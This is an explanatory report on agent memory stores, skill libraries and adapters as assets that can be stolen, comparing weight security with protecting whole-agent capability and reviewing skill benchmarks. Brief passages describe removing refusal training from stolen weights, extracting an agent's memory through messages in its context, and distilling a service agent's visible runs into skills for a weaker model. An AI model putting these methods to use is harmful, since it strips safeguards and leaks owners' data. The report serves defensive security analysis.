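# Agent memory, skill libraries and experience stores as assets to protect from theft and spread

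## Where an agent's competence is kept

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it search documents, run programs, change database records, and work through many steps to finish a task. Much of what makes an agent good at a particular job can lie outside the original model, in notes from earlier attempts, written procedures, logs, or small later changes to the model. All of these are files that someone can copy, though the copy may not be useful. If the job is dangerous, a defender has to protect whichever files hold the competence.

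An agent's competence collects outside the model because most organisations run their agents on a frozen model, meaning one that does not change between releases. Retraining needs its own infrastructure, risks wiping out older abilities and requires a new safety evaluation every time, as Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem note in *Learning on the Job* (2026). It is easier to leave the model unchanged and keep a written record of what the agent learns.

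### The parts of an agent

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to any input. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per weight, which fits the compressed number format described in *Kimi K3*, the model's documentation page from Moonshot AI. Nobody can read a model's abilities directly from such a file. Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights, so anyone with enough disk space can keep a copy.

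The harness is the software around the model that manages what the model sees, runs its tools and loads its memory and skills. It is ordinary source code that a programmer can read. It also affects how many tasks the agent completes. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model Claude Opus 4.7 the same written skills in two harnesses. It passed 61.2% of tasks in Claude Code, which is made by the model's developer, Anthropic, and 53.1% in OpenHands, which is open source.

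Tools are single operations the harness offers the model, such as searching the web or writing to a file. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish them from skills. A tool has a fixed interface and makes no decisions, while a skill also specifies when to use it, what order to follow and when to stop. Many tools are valuable because of the access behind them, which a thief would not gain by copying the code of, for example, a bank's payment tool.

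A memory store is a database of facts, lessons or past cases that the agent searches while it works. Entries are short, and at a rough guess of half a kilobyte each, a thousand would take up half a megabyte. The organisation that runs the agent usually holds the store, or a company that sells memory as a service does.

A skill is a folder of instructions for one class of tasks, often with scripts, and a skill library is a collection of these folders. Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 skills in public repositories, marketplaces and partner inventories, removing duplicates within each source but not between sources. Among the skills they could download, the median instruction file was 4.8 kilobytes and the median folder was 7.2 kilobytes, though the largest folder exceeded 1.6 gigabytes. The Kimi K3 download is about 200 million times the size of the median folder.

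Two further parts, trajectories and adapters, record experience for training. A trajectory logs what the agent saw and did in one attempt at a task, and how the attempt turned out. Kimi K3 can take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once. At the four bytes per token that Li and colleagues assume, a trajectory of that length is about four megabytes of text. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a fixed base model. At a modest setting (rank 16), one common kind of adapter stores about 229,000 numbers for a 7,168 by 7,168 weight matrix, which itself has 51 million.

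| Part | What it physically is | Rough size | Usual holder | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Files of numbers | Over a terabyte for a large model | Developer, or anyone if published | No |
| Harness | Source code | Small beside the weights | Agent vendor, or public | Yes, with programming knowledge |
| Tools | Code plus access to live systems | Small, apart from the systems behind it | Organisation running the agent | The code, yes |
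| Memory store | Database of short entries | Kilobytes to megabytes (estimate) | Organisation running the agent, or a memory vendor | Usually |
| Skill library | Folders of text and scripts | About 7 kilobytes per skill | Authors, companies, public repositories | Yes |
| Trajectories | Logs | Up to a few megabytes each (estimate) | Organisation running the agent, or the model's developer | Yes, slowly |
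| Adapter | File of numbers | Often under 1% of the base model (estimate) | Whoever trained it | No |

### How a store is written, searched and read

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the traffic between an agent and its store into two equations. Slightly simplified, they are:

action = π(x, R(M, x), g)

new M = U(M, x, action, o, r)

Here x is the current input, M is the store and g is the agent's goals. R retrieves the entries of M that are relevant to x, and the model π chooses an action based on the input, those entries and the goals. U then updates the store using what the environment returned (o) and any sign of success or failure (r). In a good design, U merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries as well as adding new ones. Each equation's output is an input to the other, so one bad entry can spoil many later actions and the entries that result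 from them.

Before saving anything to memory, a system must decide whether a run contains anything worth saving. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) prints the prompt its system uses to have a model make that decision. The model may extract at most one rule from a trajectory, and only if (1) the agent made an identifiable decision, check or revision, (2) an observed result ties that choice to progress or to an avoided error, and (3) the rule stays useful without the names, values, answers and code of the original case. An unexplained failure yields no entry. A model can also revise existing rules. In ExpeL, an earlier system whose instructions *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) reproduces, the model compares successful and failed runs, then endorses, edits, adds or removes numbered rules.

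Agents search their stores either by shared words or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Neither method is reliable for everything. *Decision Context* (2026) gives the example of a formatting rule such as "include USD", which a similarity search misses because the rule resembles none of the requests it applies to. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a system with a search component trained to pick the skill most likely to succeed, whatever the wording. A thief who took the skills without that component would presumably get less out of them.

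Reading adds the chosen entries to the model's context. Some harnesses insert them before the task, while others leave it to the agent to request them. *Decision Context* reports that agents follow entries written as directives more consistently than descriptions of past corrections. It also warns that retrieving a rule for a case it does not fit can make the agent perform worse than it would with no memory.

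### One lesson, from failure to reuse

Tablan and colleagues ran the whole cycle on a simulated bank. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, so they have an interest in the result, though they have released their data. A second model plays the customer. The agent can search about 700 policy documents and use tools that change the bank's database. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state, whether or not the customer sounds satisfied. The steps below are theirs, but the customer, the tool names and the rule are invented.

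A customer finds that a hotel has charged her card twice and wants the money back. The agent searches the policies, misses the relevant one and calls a tool named issue_credit, which pays her from the bank's own funds. She is satisfied, but the run fails because the bank should have opened a dispute with the hotel.

When the conversation is over, the correct sequence of actions arrives: call file_dispute with the reason "duplicate_charge". At a real bank this might come from a reviewer or a resolved ticket. The harness compares it with what the agent did and marks where they part. Then the same agent, in a separate turn, writes a rule with this difference in front of it. The prompt requires the form WHEN (situation) THEN (action), with tool names and decisive values copied exactly and the customer's details replaced by placeholders. If a decisive value is missing, the harness refuses the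 entry and lists the gap. What finally goes into the store is this:

> VERIFIED RULE: duplicate card charge. WHEN a customer reports that one merchant took the same amount twice and asks for the money back THEN call file_dispute with reason "duplicate_charge". Do not call issue_credit.

Along with the rule goes a search phrase, worded as the question a later agent would ask in the middle of a task.

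A week later, another customer complains that a restaurant has charged him twice. The harness has added a reminder to his first message, telling the agent to search its memory before it answers. The search ranks entries by relevance and by a trust score based on ratings from earlier use, and it returns the rule. The reminder requires the agent to follow the rule or state why it does not apply. The agent files the dispute and rates the rule after the conversation. Only about two hundred characters in a database have changed since the first customer, and the model is exactly the same.

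The design has some safeguards against bad lessons. The harness saves nothing to the store during a conversation, so the agent cannot save a confident mistake halfway through. In one version of the experiment, the agent learns only whether it passed or failed. After a failure, it may record which action to avoid (here, issue_credit) but must not guess the right one. If a similar-looking case turns out to need a different action, say a charge for a cancelled booking, the agent writes one rule with two branches instead of two conflicting rules.

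### The same lesson in other forms

The bank could have saved the lesson as a skill. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which sets out a widely used file format, requires a folder with a file named SKILL.md that opens with a name and a description. An invented one for the duplicate charge might look like this:

```
---
name: duplicate-charge
description: Resolves repeated card charges from one merchant.
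  Use when a customer wants a second, identical charge returned.
---
1. List the customer's card transactions for the past 60 days.
2. Run scripts/find_duplicates.py to confirm the match.
3. Call file_dispute with reason "duplicate_charge".
4. Do not call issue_credit.
```

At startup the harness loads only the name and description of every skill, about 100 tokens each. When a task fits a description, the agent reads the whole file, and it opens scripts and reference documents only as it needs them. The description therefore serves the same purpose as the search phrase in the memory store. Skills can also change with experience. In *Memento-Skills*, a model reads the log of a failed attempt and picks the skill most responsible for the failure, and a further step rewrites that skill's files. The system then tests the new version on a case it has generated, and restores the old version if the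 test fails.

A trajectory would store the lesson as the full log of the hotel conversation, including every message, every policy search, the wrong call to issue_credit and the verdict of failure. A replay buffer holds such logs so that a model can train on them again. The log of the failed attempt does not state a rule, so a person would have to work out the lesson by comparing that log with one in which the agent filed the dispute, and training has to extract it too. The log also contains the customer's name and account details unless someone has removed them.

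Finally, the lesson can be stored as a change to the model's weights, with no text. Training on examples of the right action shifts many weights slightly, which makes the agent more likely to call file_dispute when a customer describes a double charge. The bank would save the result as a new set of weights or as an adapter. No line in the file corresponds to the hotel, so nobody could remove the lesson by finding and deleting it there.

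### Capability, uplift and retention

Comparing these assets requires a measure of what each is worth. The measure used here is capability, an agent's expected success rate over a stated class of tasks, given its model m, harness h, tools u and store s. It is written C(m, h, u, s). An agent that completes on average 70 of every 100 refund requests has a capability of 70% on that class of tasks. Changing the model, harness, tools or store can change this figure, as switching between two harnesses did for Claude Opus 4.7.

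Two measures follow. Uplift is what the store adds with everything else held fixed:

uplift = C(m, h, u, s) − C(m, h, u, no store)

Retention compares a recipient of the store, who may have another model, harness and tools, with the original owner:

retention = recipient's uplift ÷ owner's uplift

(Tablan and colleagues use "retention" for something else, namely whether an agent that has solved a task solves it again on the next try.)

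All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Agent | Without the store | With the store | Uplift | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original owner | 40% | 70% | 30 points | – |
| Recipient with a weaker model | 20% | 35% | 15 points | 0.5 |
| Recipient with a stronger model | 65% | 74% | 9 points | 0.3 |
| Recipient with ill-matched tools | 30% | 27% | −3 points | −0.1 |

The stronger recipient keeps less of the uplift than the weaker one but still ends up more capable than the owner. Retention therefore measures how well a store transfers, but a defender also needs the final success rate to judge how worrying the recipient has become. Part of the difference in retention is a ceiling effect, since an agent already at 65% has little room to improve. Li and colleagues correct for this with a normalised gain, which divides the uplift by the room left. This reverses the order of the two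 recipients in the invented figures, where the weaker one closes 15 of 80 missing points, or 19%, and the stronger one 9 of 35, or 26%.

The measured uplift also depends on the baseline. In the bank experiment, the agent without memory could already search every policy document, and the uplift would probably look larger against an agent with no documents. Li and colleagues caution that a skill lengthens the text the model works from, so some of the gain they measured might come simply from having more text. Retention is also very unstable when the owner's uplift is close to zero.

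How much a store helps also depends on the class of tasks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operation needs ten steps in a row and that the steps succeed or fail independently. The whole operation succeeds about 11% of the time if each step has an 80% chance of success, and about 35% of the time if each has a 90% chance. A store that adds those ten points to each step would therefore more than triple the operation's success rate, which a test made of short tasks could miss.

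### Four tests for a store worth protecting

An asset is proliferation-relevant if copying it would give a new actor a dangerous capability that they could not otherwise get as soon or as cheaply. A store has to pass four tests to meet this definition.

To warrant protection, stored experience must make an agent more capable at tasks where success could do serious harm. The duplicate-charge rule plainly does not. The available evidence is also thinnest on this point. Experiments on bank customers and office work can show how stores function, but leave open whether a store built up over many attempts at, say, breaking into networks would add as much.

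The store must also work for whoever takes it. The bank's rule names the tool file_dispute, so it would fail as written at a bank whose tool has another name, but someone who can read the rule could fix that in seconds. The same lesson in an adapter is harder to reuse elsewhere, because an adapter fits the base model it was trained on and nobody can edit it by hand. Retention measures how well the store works for a particular taker, not for takers in general.

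The owner must also be able to withhold the store. Guarding a private copy of a skill achieves little if the same skill is in a public repository, and a company that ships skills to its customers' machines has given up most of its control. The weights of Kimi K3 fail this test. If a store needs only a model of that class, a thief can get the model legitimately, and the store may be the only part still missing.

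Lastly, the store must be costly to rebuild, and its size is a poor guide to that. Any clerk in the bank's disputes department could write the duplicate-charge rule from memory, but a whole store is harder to recreate. To fill one, Tablan and colleagues ran 388 simulated conversations per model, with the correct answer supplied after each failure. The benchmark already included those answers. A real organisation would have to find them, which is likely to be the main expense when the work is difficult.

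Li and colleagues tested something close to having a good model write an agent's skills afresh instead of stealing them. In three configurations, the agent wrote its own skills before attempting the tasks and scored between 8.1 and 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while skills from human experts helped the same agents considerably. Some of the deficit came from skills that were confidently wrong. Other causes included skills that the agent never found again and effort spent writing them instead of solving the task, so the experiment does not prove that the models lacked the knowledge. It is still evidence against assuming that a thief could regenerate any store on request. The answer will change as models improve, since a store that is hard to rebuild with one generation may be easy to rebuild with the next.

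## Three views of what needs protecting

Few organisations can guard every part of an agent equally well, and people who study the problem disagree about where to start. Some would secure the weights first. Others argue that a defender has to protect an agent's whole ability to do a task, whichever files it comes from. A third group expects agents to outgrow written stores because lasting skills will have to be stored in the weights. This third view is more a forecast about technology than a security policy, but it greatly affects what a thief would want.

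### Weights first

The standard case for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and 6 government specialists in information security. RAND calls the weights a "critical leverage point" because of what a thief gains from them and what a company can realistically protect.

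Training a leading model takes huge amounts of data, unpublished methods and a great deal of computing power. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights are the product of that spending. Someone who copies them still needs the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), but can perhaps infer it from the files. Beyond that, the thief needs only enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

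Weights are also easier to protect than the other ingredients. They fill terabytes, so a defender has some chance of noticing or blocking a copy. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many staff need to know it. Much training data comes from the public web or commercial suppliers, so the company never had sole control of it. Hardly anyone needs to read the weights as a file, because staff and customers can use the model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it.

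RAND describes the architecture, training data and source code as important but leaves them outside its scope. It also excludes models whose developers have published the weights.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) restated the case in July. Its authors come from RAND, from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and from five other organisations. They argue that a thief with the weights can reproduce a model's capabilities without doing the research behind them. They add that much of what makes a model refuse dangerous requests is in the weights, and a thief can remove it by training the model on relatively few examples, with no loss of capability. The thief then has a permanent, unrestricted copy that can be passed on, whereas a customer who tricks a model with a prompt gets only a temporary lapse.

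However, the fourteen workshop experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted did not put weights first when they scored possible projects for importance. A national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI assets came first, followed by sharing threat information and then permission rules for agents. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield weights, code and data during processing, came fourth. A tamper-proof hardware module for storing and running weights came eighth.

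The module does not appear on a second list of the ten most cost-effective projects, which starts with a public hub of security resources. To calculate cost-effectiveness, the researchers divided importance by effort, which seven further experts judged, and by the number of existing projects plus one. A difficult field with existing projects therefore scores low even if it is very important. Neither list includes agent memory or skills, though confidential computing could protect them along with everything else on the same hardware.

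Small differences in the importance ranking mean little, because Gekker and colleagues stretched a five-point scale so that a 4 counted as 10 and a 5 as 100. The weight module averaged 35.5. If all 14 participants scored it, two of them changing a 4 to a 5 would have raised its average to about 48.4, above the 46.9 of the top-ranked deterrence strategy.

The authors also disclose conflicts of interest. Irregular sells security assessments and red-teaming (simulated attacks) to AI companies, and specifications for red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, and two of the authors hold equity in it. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing agents, a business close to the permission rules that ranked third for importance. RAND told its peer reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for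 bias. Neither company's disclosed interests cover the weight module, so they give less reason to doubt the case for securing weights than the case for red-teaming.

### The whole agent

In *From Service Access to Capability Theft*, Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should protect an agent's task-solving capability, and that guarding only weights, system prompts (an agent's standing instructions) or individual skill files is too narrow. This capability is close to the measure C defined earlier. A company that sells an agent for reviewing contracts, for example, is selling reliable contract review, which the paper attributes to the model, harness, skills, tools and working environment together. As a sign of what such a capability can be worth, the paper cites Harvey, a company with specialised legal agents that reached a valuation of $11 billion in March 2026.

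On this view, an attacker wants the work done and has no particular interest in the files. If the attacker can reach the same success rate without touching the weights, perfect weight security would not protect what the owner cares about.

Lyu and colleagues consider an attacker who is a paying customer of the service and runs a weaker, published model of his own. The service shows customers its agent's tool calls, intermediate results and checks so that they can follow and audit the work, and the attacker uses these to improve his own agent's skills. Stealing the skill files would not have been enough, because in the experiments a weaker agent given the skills of the service's agent (the victim) still performed far worse than the victim. Lyu and colleagues call this shortfall the skill execution gap. The weaker agent closed most of it only after they rewrote the skills using what the victim's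 runs revealed. Some of the know-how was in the unwritten ways the stronger agent checked its work and recovered from errors.

*Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, divides the work among these parts similarly. The agent has to work out again anything the harness doesn't show the model. So an agent without its stores would be as clever as before, but it would repeat a lot of old work and presumably some old mistakes.

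The written part of this know-how is also much easier to steal than weights. Skills are small, readable files in formats that many agents can load. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, copying the weights of Kimi K3 would take about 35 hours, while copying a thousand skill folders of median size would take about 0.6 seconds. A defender who watches for unusually large transfers would not notice the skill folders being copied.

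Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND have since raised a similar concern in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which examines how to protect the techniques and design know-how, including harnesses, behind AI systems. Some of the most valuable ideas are compact enough to leak in a casual conversation, so they lack what the researchers call the "size defense" of weights. The researchers also warn that cheap techniques applied after training, including better harnesses and prompts, could let small teams or even individuals get more out of published models without paying to train one.

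That warning links the argument to dangerous capabilities, which Lyu and colleagues do not study. They are concerned with a company's lost revenue, and an agent that reviews contracts well does not threaten the public. The same reasoning may still apply to harmful tasks, since what a published model lacks for some of them might be a tested procedure.

The advice to "protect the whole capability" is hard to follow, though, because it sets no priorities for a security team. Following it would also mean hiding some of the evidence that customers use to check the agent's work, which would make the service worse.

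### Experience in the weights

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, doubts in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) that written notes can ever convey the most demanding skills. He imagines an endless line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each reads any notes left by earlier students, plays for a single session and adds notes for the next. Patel claims that no text they could write would let a later student play well on the first attempt, because the experience eventually has to go into somebody's brain. For the same reason, he thinks agents that only pass text files from one session to the next will not do whole jobs as well as people do.

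Patel does not discuss theft here, but someone who steals the notes would be in the same position as the next student in the line. If Patel is right, a store of text is of little use to a thief for work that resembles playing the saxophone.

Patel expects a model that learns as it works, with its developer updating the weights every day from millions of sessions. Current safety checks tend to assume that training ends before deployment begins. Patel thinks this boundary will disappear, and suggests that any government evaluations be monthly or quarterly inspections. He expects models with different experiences to grow less alike. He also thinks the leading developer would pull further ahead, because the best model would attract the most demanding work and learn from it, and customers would find it expensive to leave a model that had learned their business.

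A defender would then be guarding weights again. RAND had in mind weights that come from one expensive training run and that a company can secure in a few places, whereas a model that keeps learning produces a new version each day, and perhaps a separate version for each large customer. A stolen copy would lack whatever the model learned after the theft. If the learned change fits into an adapter, the valuable part is again a small file that a thief can move quickly, though he would also need the base model to use it. If the change requires a complete new set of weights, the thief would have to move terabytes of data, which still offers some protection.

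The saxophone example favors Patel's argument because even excellent players cannot put most of what their fingers do into words, whereas the steps of a bank's refund procedure are easy to write down. His students also know nothing at the start, but a model has already had extensive training, so it is more like a professional musician reading a colleague's notes on one awkward piece. A skill can also contain a script that the agent runs exactly as written, while a student cannot follow written notes that exactly.

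As a rule of thumb, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends further training when a task depends on implicit knowledge, and written instructions when someone can specify the task completely. Many jobs need both. It is an open question whether the tasks that worry security agencies depend more on implicit knowledge, like the saxophone, or on what can be written down, like the refund. The answer probably differs from one kind of harm to another.

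There is also a practical objection. The routines agents need depend on tools and company conventions, and *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) points out that these change faster than developers retrain their models. Someone can correct a skill file in a minute. Patel's daily updates would remove much of this difficulty if they worked reliably.

A more cautious version of the view does not treat text and weights as rivals. It counts an agent as a continual learner if the agent changes in lasting ways while it is in use. Five parts of an agent can change like this:

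- the weights
- the context window, meaning the text that the model has in front of it
- the memory, which may hold text or numbers taken from the model's internal activity
- the harness
- the tools

By this definition, skill files and the notes that coding agents keep about a project are already early forms of continual learning. The learning is more effective if an agent updates itself constantly, gets useful knowledge and abilities out of limited experience, and keeps its old abilities.

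People who take this position still see a strong case that some of the learning requires weight updates. Models struggle with many interrelated facts in the context window, which limits how many new insights they can use together as text. Supporters of this view also compare agents with human researchers, who become much better at running a whole project after years of practice. Agents have collectively gathered research experience far faster than any person could, but neither their notes nor the existing ways of updating the agents have brought the same improvement. Still, these supporters are unsure which kind of update will prevail, and they think AI could advance a long way without a breakthrough in continual learning.

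### Where the views are compatible

A defender can accept much of all three views at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the protection of know-how as an addition to weight security, so an organisation first secures its models to a suitable level and then adds further measures. They also note that stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen technique can improve many generations of models, but only for someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it.

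Skills and memories probably fall in between, since a thief could use them immediately but only with a good enough model. They also do not fit neatly into the scheme, because a skill that records a new technique would count as know-how, while a log of customer conversations looks more like the raw data that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude.

The best target also depends on what the thief already has. The entries in this table are reasoned expectations and nobody has measured them.

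| The thief already has | What stolen weights would add | What a stolen store would add |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, but only a weak model | A far stronger model, with safeguards that the thief can remove | Perhaps little, if the model cannot follow the skills |
| A published model that is almost as good | A modest improvement | Possibly the main thing missing |
| Paid access to the same model | Freedom from the provider's monitoring and refusals | The owner's experience, ready to use |

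RAND's argument is most convincing when the thief has only a weak model. As published models improve, more potential thieves move into the second row, which strengthens the case for guarding the rest of the agent. If Patel is right, the weights will come to contain the experience, and the two columns will gradually merge.

### Where they part

How much a defender should spend on protecting stores depends on how much they improve the agent. If memories and skills raise its success rate by two or three percentage points, the defender can reasonably spend almost everything on protecting the weights. That would be a serious mistake if the gain were thirty points on hard tasks. Short tests are not enough to determine the gain, because Patel's claim is about whole jobs and small gains compound, as in the earlier ten-step example.

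It also matters whether a store still works when moved to another model. A large skill execution gap supports RAND's position, because weak models would gain little from stolen skills and securing strong models would also protect the stores. This protection ends when a developer publishes a model strong enough to follow the skills. It may end sooner if attackers can adapt the skills to weaker models, as Lyu and colleagues report doing.

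It is also unclear whether learning in the weights will overtake learning in text. A direct test would give one copy of a model a written store of experience, train another copy on the same experience, and compare how they do on new tasks and what each has forgotten. If the trained copy did much better, that would support Patel, and the theft of text stores would become a temporary worry. If the copy with the written store did about as well, developers would have good reasons to stay with text, since they can read, correct and delete it.

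The views also rest on different assumptions about how easily each asset can be stolen. Weight security relies on an interface that returns the model's answers but never its weights. Gekker and colleagues concede that, even with their hardware module, an attacker could train another model on the answers, and they describe the problem as unsolved for many uses. Stores have a different weakness, because an agent has to load a memory into the same context in which it reads strangers' messages, and a stranger may be able to get the agent to reveal it. A company also has to keep its stores wherever its agents work, which may be on thousands of customers' machines.

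Finally, secrecy may not last long enough to be worth the effort. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long a piece of know-how stays valuable. It ends when something better replaces the know-how or another group discovers it independently. A skill can lose its value in either of these ways, or when new models can do the task without it. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, expects export controls and similar tools to delay the spread of AI but doubts that they can contain it permanently. He argues that controlling the models matters less in the long run than controlling whatever else people need to cause harm with them. That could include a store that holds a working procedure for a dangerous task.

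## How much memory and skills add to an agent

Researchers measure what a store adds by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. Skills are easy to test this way because an experimenter can delete a folder and run the task again. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem ran a similar comparison with a memory store in their simulated bank.

### The same agent with and without skills

In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks. Each task runs in a container, an isolated computer environment with the data the agent needs. When the agent finishes, a test script marks its output as a pass or a fail. The tasks' contributors estimated that a specialist working without AI would need more than an hour for each of 81 tasks, and more than four hours for 28 of those. Every combination attempted every task three times without skills and three times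 with them, for a total of 9,396 attempts.

Average success rose 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, but GLM 5.1, a model with published weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, gained 25.7 points, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model in the test, gained only 4.1. Flash Lite opened the task's skills in fewer than half of its attempts, and when it did open them, it passed less than 30% of the time. Even an excellent skill library would therefore be of little use to a thief with a model like Flash Lite.

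The gain also varied by subject, with skills adding 28.8 points in natural science and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues think skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in a model's training data. In one task, the agent has to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, the agents improvised their own statistics and passed 1.9% of attempts. With a skill that named the statistical distribution the US Geological Survey uses and gave the code for fitting it, they passed 68.5%. That method is public and any hydrologist could write a replacement for the skill, so a store can add a great deal without containing any secret.

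On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills made the agents slightly worse, by at most 7.4 points. When Li and colleagues read such attempts, they found skills that prescribed an elaborate procedure where a simple one would have worked, displaced an approach the model was already good at, or directed the agent to software it could not debug. Skills added 19.0 points on tasks that came with two or three of them, but only 10.1 on tasks with four or more. The tasks in these groups differ in other ways, so the number of skills may not be the cause, but it is still possible that a few files provide most of a large library's value.

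### Keeping the answers out

Skills that contained the answers would invalidate the experiment, so contributors had to supply skills that covered a whole class of problems and were developed independently of the benchmark. These skills came from public repositories or the contributors' own earlier experience. The task instructions never mention a skill, so the agent has to notice that one applies. An automatic check rejects any skill that includes filenames, constants, expected outputs or command sequences from the task or its solution. Human reviewers then ran each task with and without its skills and looked for shortcuts. Only 87 of the 400 submitted tasks passed.

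These rules guard against leaked answers, but reviewers created a different bias by also removing tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The benchmark's skills are also unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on the quality scale Li and colleagues devised, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The 16.6 points are therefore an estimate of what good skills add to work that needs them, and the average file in a company's skill library probably adds less.

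Skills help much less when they are less complete. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan et al., 2026) gave agents human-written skills with deliberate gaps and tested the agents on 90 tasks harder than the ones the skills covered. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 35.6% of these tasks without skills and 36.7% with them. In another version, the model revised the skills after failing practice tasks, and it then passed 28.9% of the harder tasks. That is only six tasks fewer than without skills, so the difference may be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that the revisions helped.

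### What skills do to the gap between models

The SkillsBench results also let us compare the value of a better model with that of a store. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest in the test, and GLM 5.1 is a weaker model that anyone can download. Both ran in the OpenHands harness.

| Who has the skills | GPT-5.5 | GLM 5.1 | Lead of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51.5% | 32.7% | 18.8 points |
| Both | 67.3% | 58.4% | 8.9 points |
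| Only GLM 5.1 | 51.5% | 58.4% | −6.9 points |
| Only GPT-5.5 | 67.3% | 32.7% | 34.6 points |

On these tasks, a rival with a weaker model would gain more by stealing the skill folders than by stealing the stronger model's weights. Suppose a company runs GPT-5.5 with these skills, while a rival runs GLM 5.1 without them. The company leads by 34.6 points. If the rival steals the skills, the lead shrinks to 8.9 points. If it steals the weights of GPT-5.5 but not the skills, it reaches 51.5% and is still 15.8 points behind.

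This result is striking for anyone who would secure the weights first, but it is not robust. By Li and colleagues' formula for error margins, each of these success rates is uncertain by about six points either way, so the 6.9-point difference between the skills and the weights could be chance. The benchmark also favours skills, because its reviewers kept the tasks on which skills help. People wrote these skills, so the comparison does not show whether a weaker agent could use what a stronger one had learned.

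It is safer to conclude that good skills can improve an agent about as much as switching to a considerably stronger model, but only if the agent's current model is good enough to use them. Flash Lite with skills scored 20.1%, still well below GLM 5.1 without any.

### Seven cybersecurity tasks

Cybersecurity is the SkillsBench category closest to a dangerous capability. Average success there rose from 29.5% to 48.4% with skills. But the category has only seven tasks, and Li and colleagues advise readers to treat results from such a small group as descriptive. Most of the tasks are also defensive, such as repairing known flaws, detecting intrusions and checking software for vulnerable components. Two tasks involve fuzzing, a technique that both attackers and defenders use to expose bugs by feeding a program unusual inputs.

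Two tasks account for the whole gain. Success rose from zero to 81.5% on a task that involves detecting an intrusion, and from 1.9% to 61.1% on an audit of software components. The other five tasks got worse by about 1.7 points on average, so the overall average gain of 18.9 points doesn't describe any of the seven well. If stores for offensive work have similarly uneven effects, a defender would need to know which tasks a store makes possible, not just the average gain.

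### Polished skills or a plain record

Experience can help an agent even if nobody turns it into skills. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work), ordered so that earlier tasks exercised abilities that later ones needed. After every task, the agent received feedback from the evaluator and could write a new skill or revise an old one. For comparison, the same models also did the tasks with their history and skills wiped each time. Agents that kept their history and skills did better in 14 of 15 pairings of model and field, or in 13 if tasks with invalid outputs are counted.

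Guan and colleagues then tried a version in which the agent kept its earlier context and the feedback but wrote no skills. They ran it with two models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7, in law, finance and healthcare. Averaged over those six pairings, with 100 as a perfect score, the results were:

| What the agent kept from earlier tasks | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.5 |
| Context and feedback, without skills | 56.9 |
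| A skill library that it maintained | 56.8 |

A lasting record of earlier tasks and feedback is itself a store, and it added about ten points in this experiment. The experiment casts doubt only on the extra value of writing the experience up as skills. That value also varied by task. Skills helped more when a task called for a repeatable procedure or an exactly formatted output, while the plain record was often better for open-ended questions.

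Some of the ten points may come from learning how the evaluator marks answers. On short-answer healthcare questions, GPT-5.3-Codex's exact-match rate rose from 32.1% to 85.7% with either the plain record or the skill library. Feedback on the expected form of an answer could explain part of this increase, and that part would be useless to a thief who wanted to use the stolen material for other tasks.

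Lei and colleagues found something similar across ten model configurations. Agents with access to the raw trajectories of earlier attempts often did better than agents with skills distilled from them, apparently because the distillation discarded details that later proved useful. A company that secures its skill library but leaves its logs on a shared drive may therefore be protecting the less useful of the two. Skills are still shorter than raw trajectories, which matters as records accumulate. An agent can fit the record of a hundred tasks in its context more easily than the record of ten thousand, and at some point it needs a summary or a way to search.

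The number of skills in a library is a poor guide to its value. In experiments by Guan and colleagues, the weakest model, GPT-4o, wrote more skills than the stronger models but reused them less often.

### What a store costs to rebuild

Thieves have little reason to steal skills they can easily recreate. In SkillsBench, agents that wrote their own skills did worse than agents with none, which suggests that skills are hard to recreate. But a determined thief would face an easier problem than the one Li and colleagues set. They told the agent writing the skills not to solve the task, so it had no attempts to learn from and no feedback on what worked. In the clearest success among the runs they examined, the agent wrote a skill listing the elements the test script would check, which made it only an answer sheet for one task.

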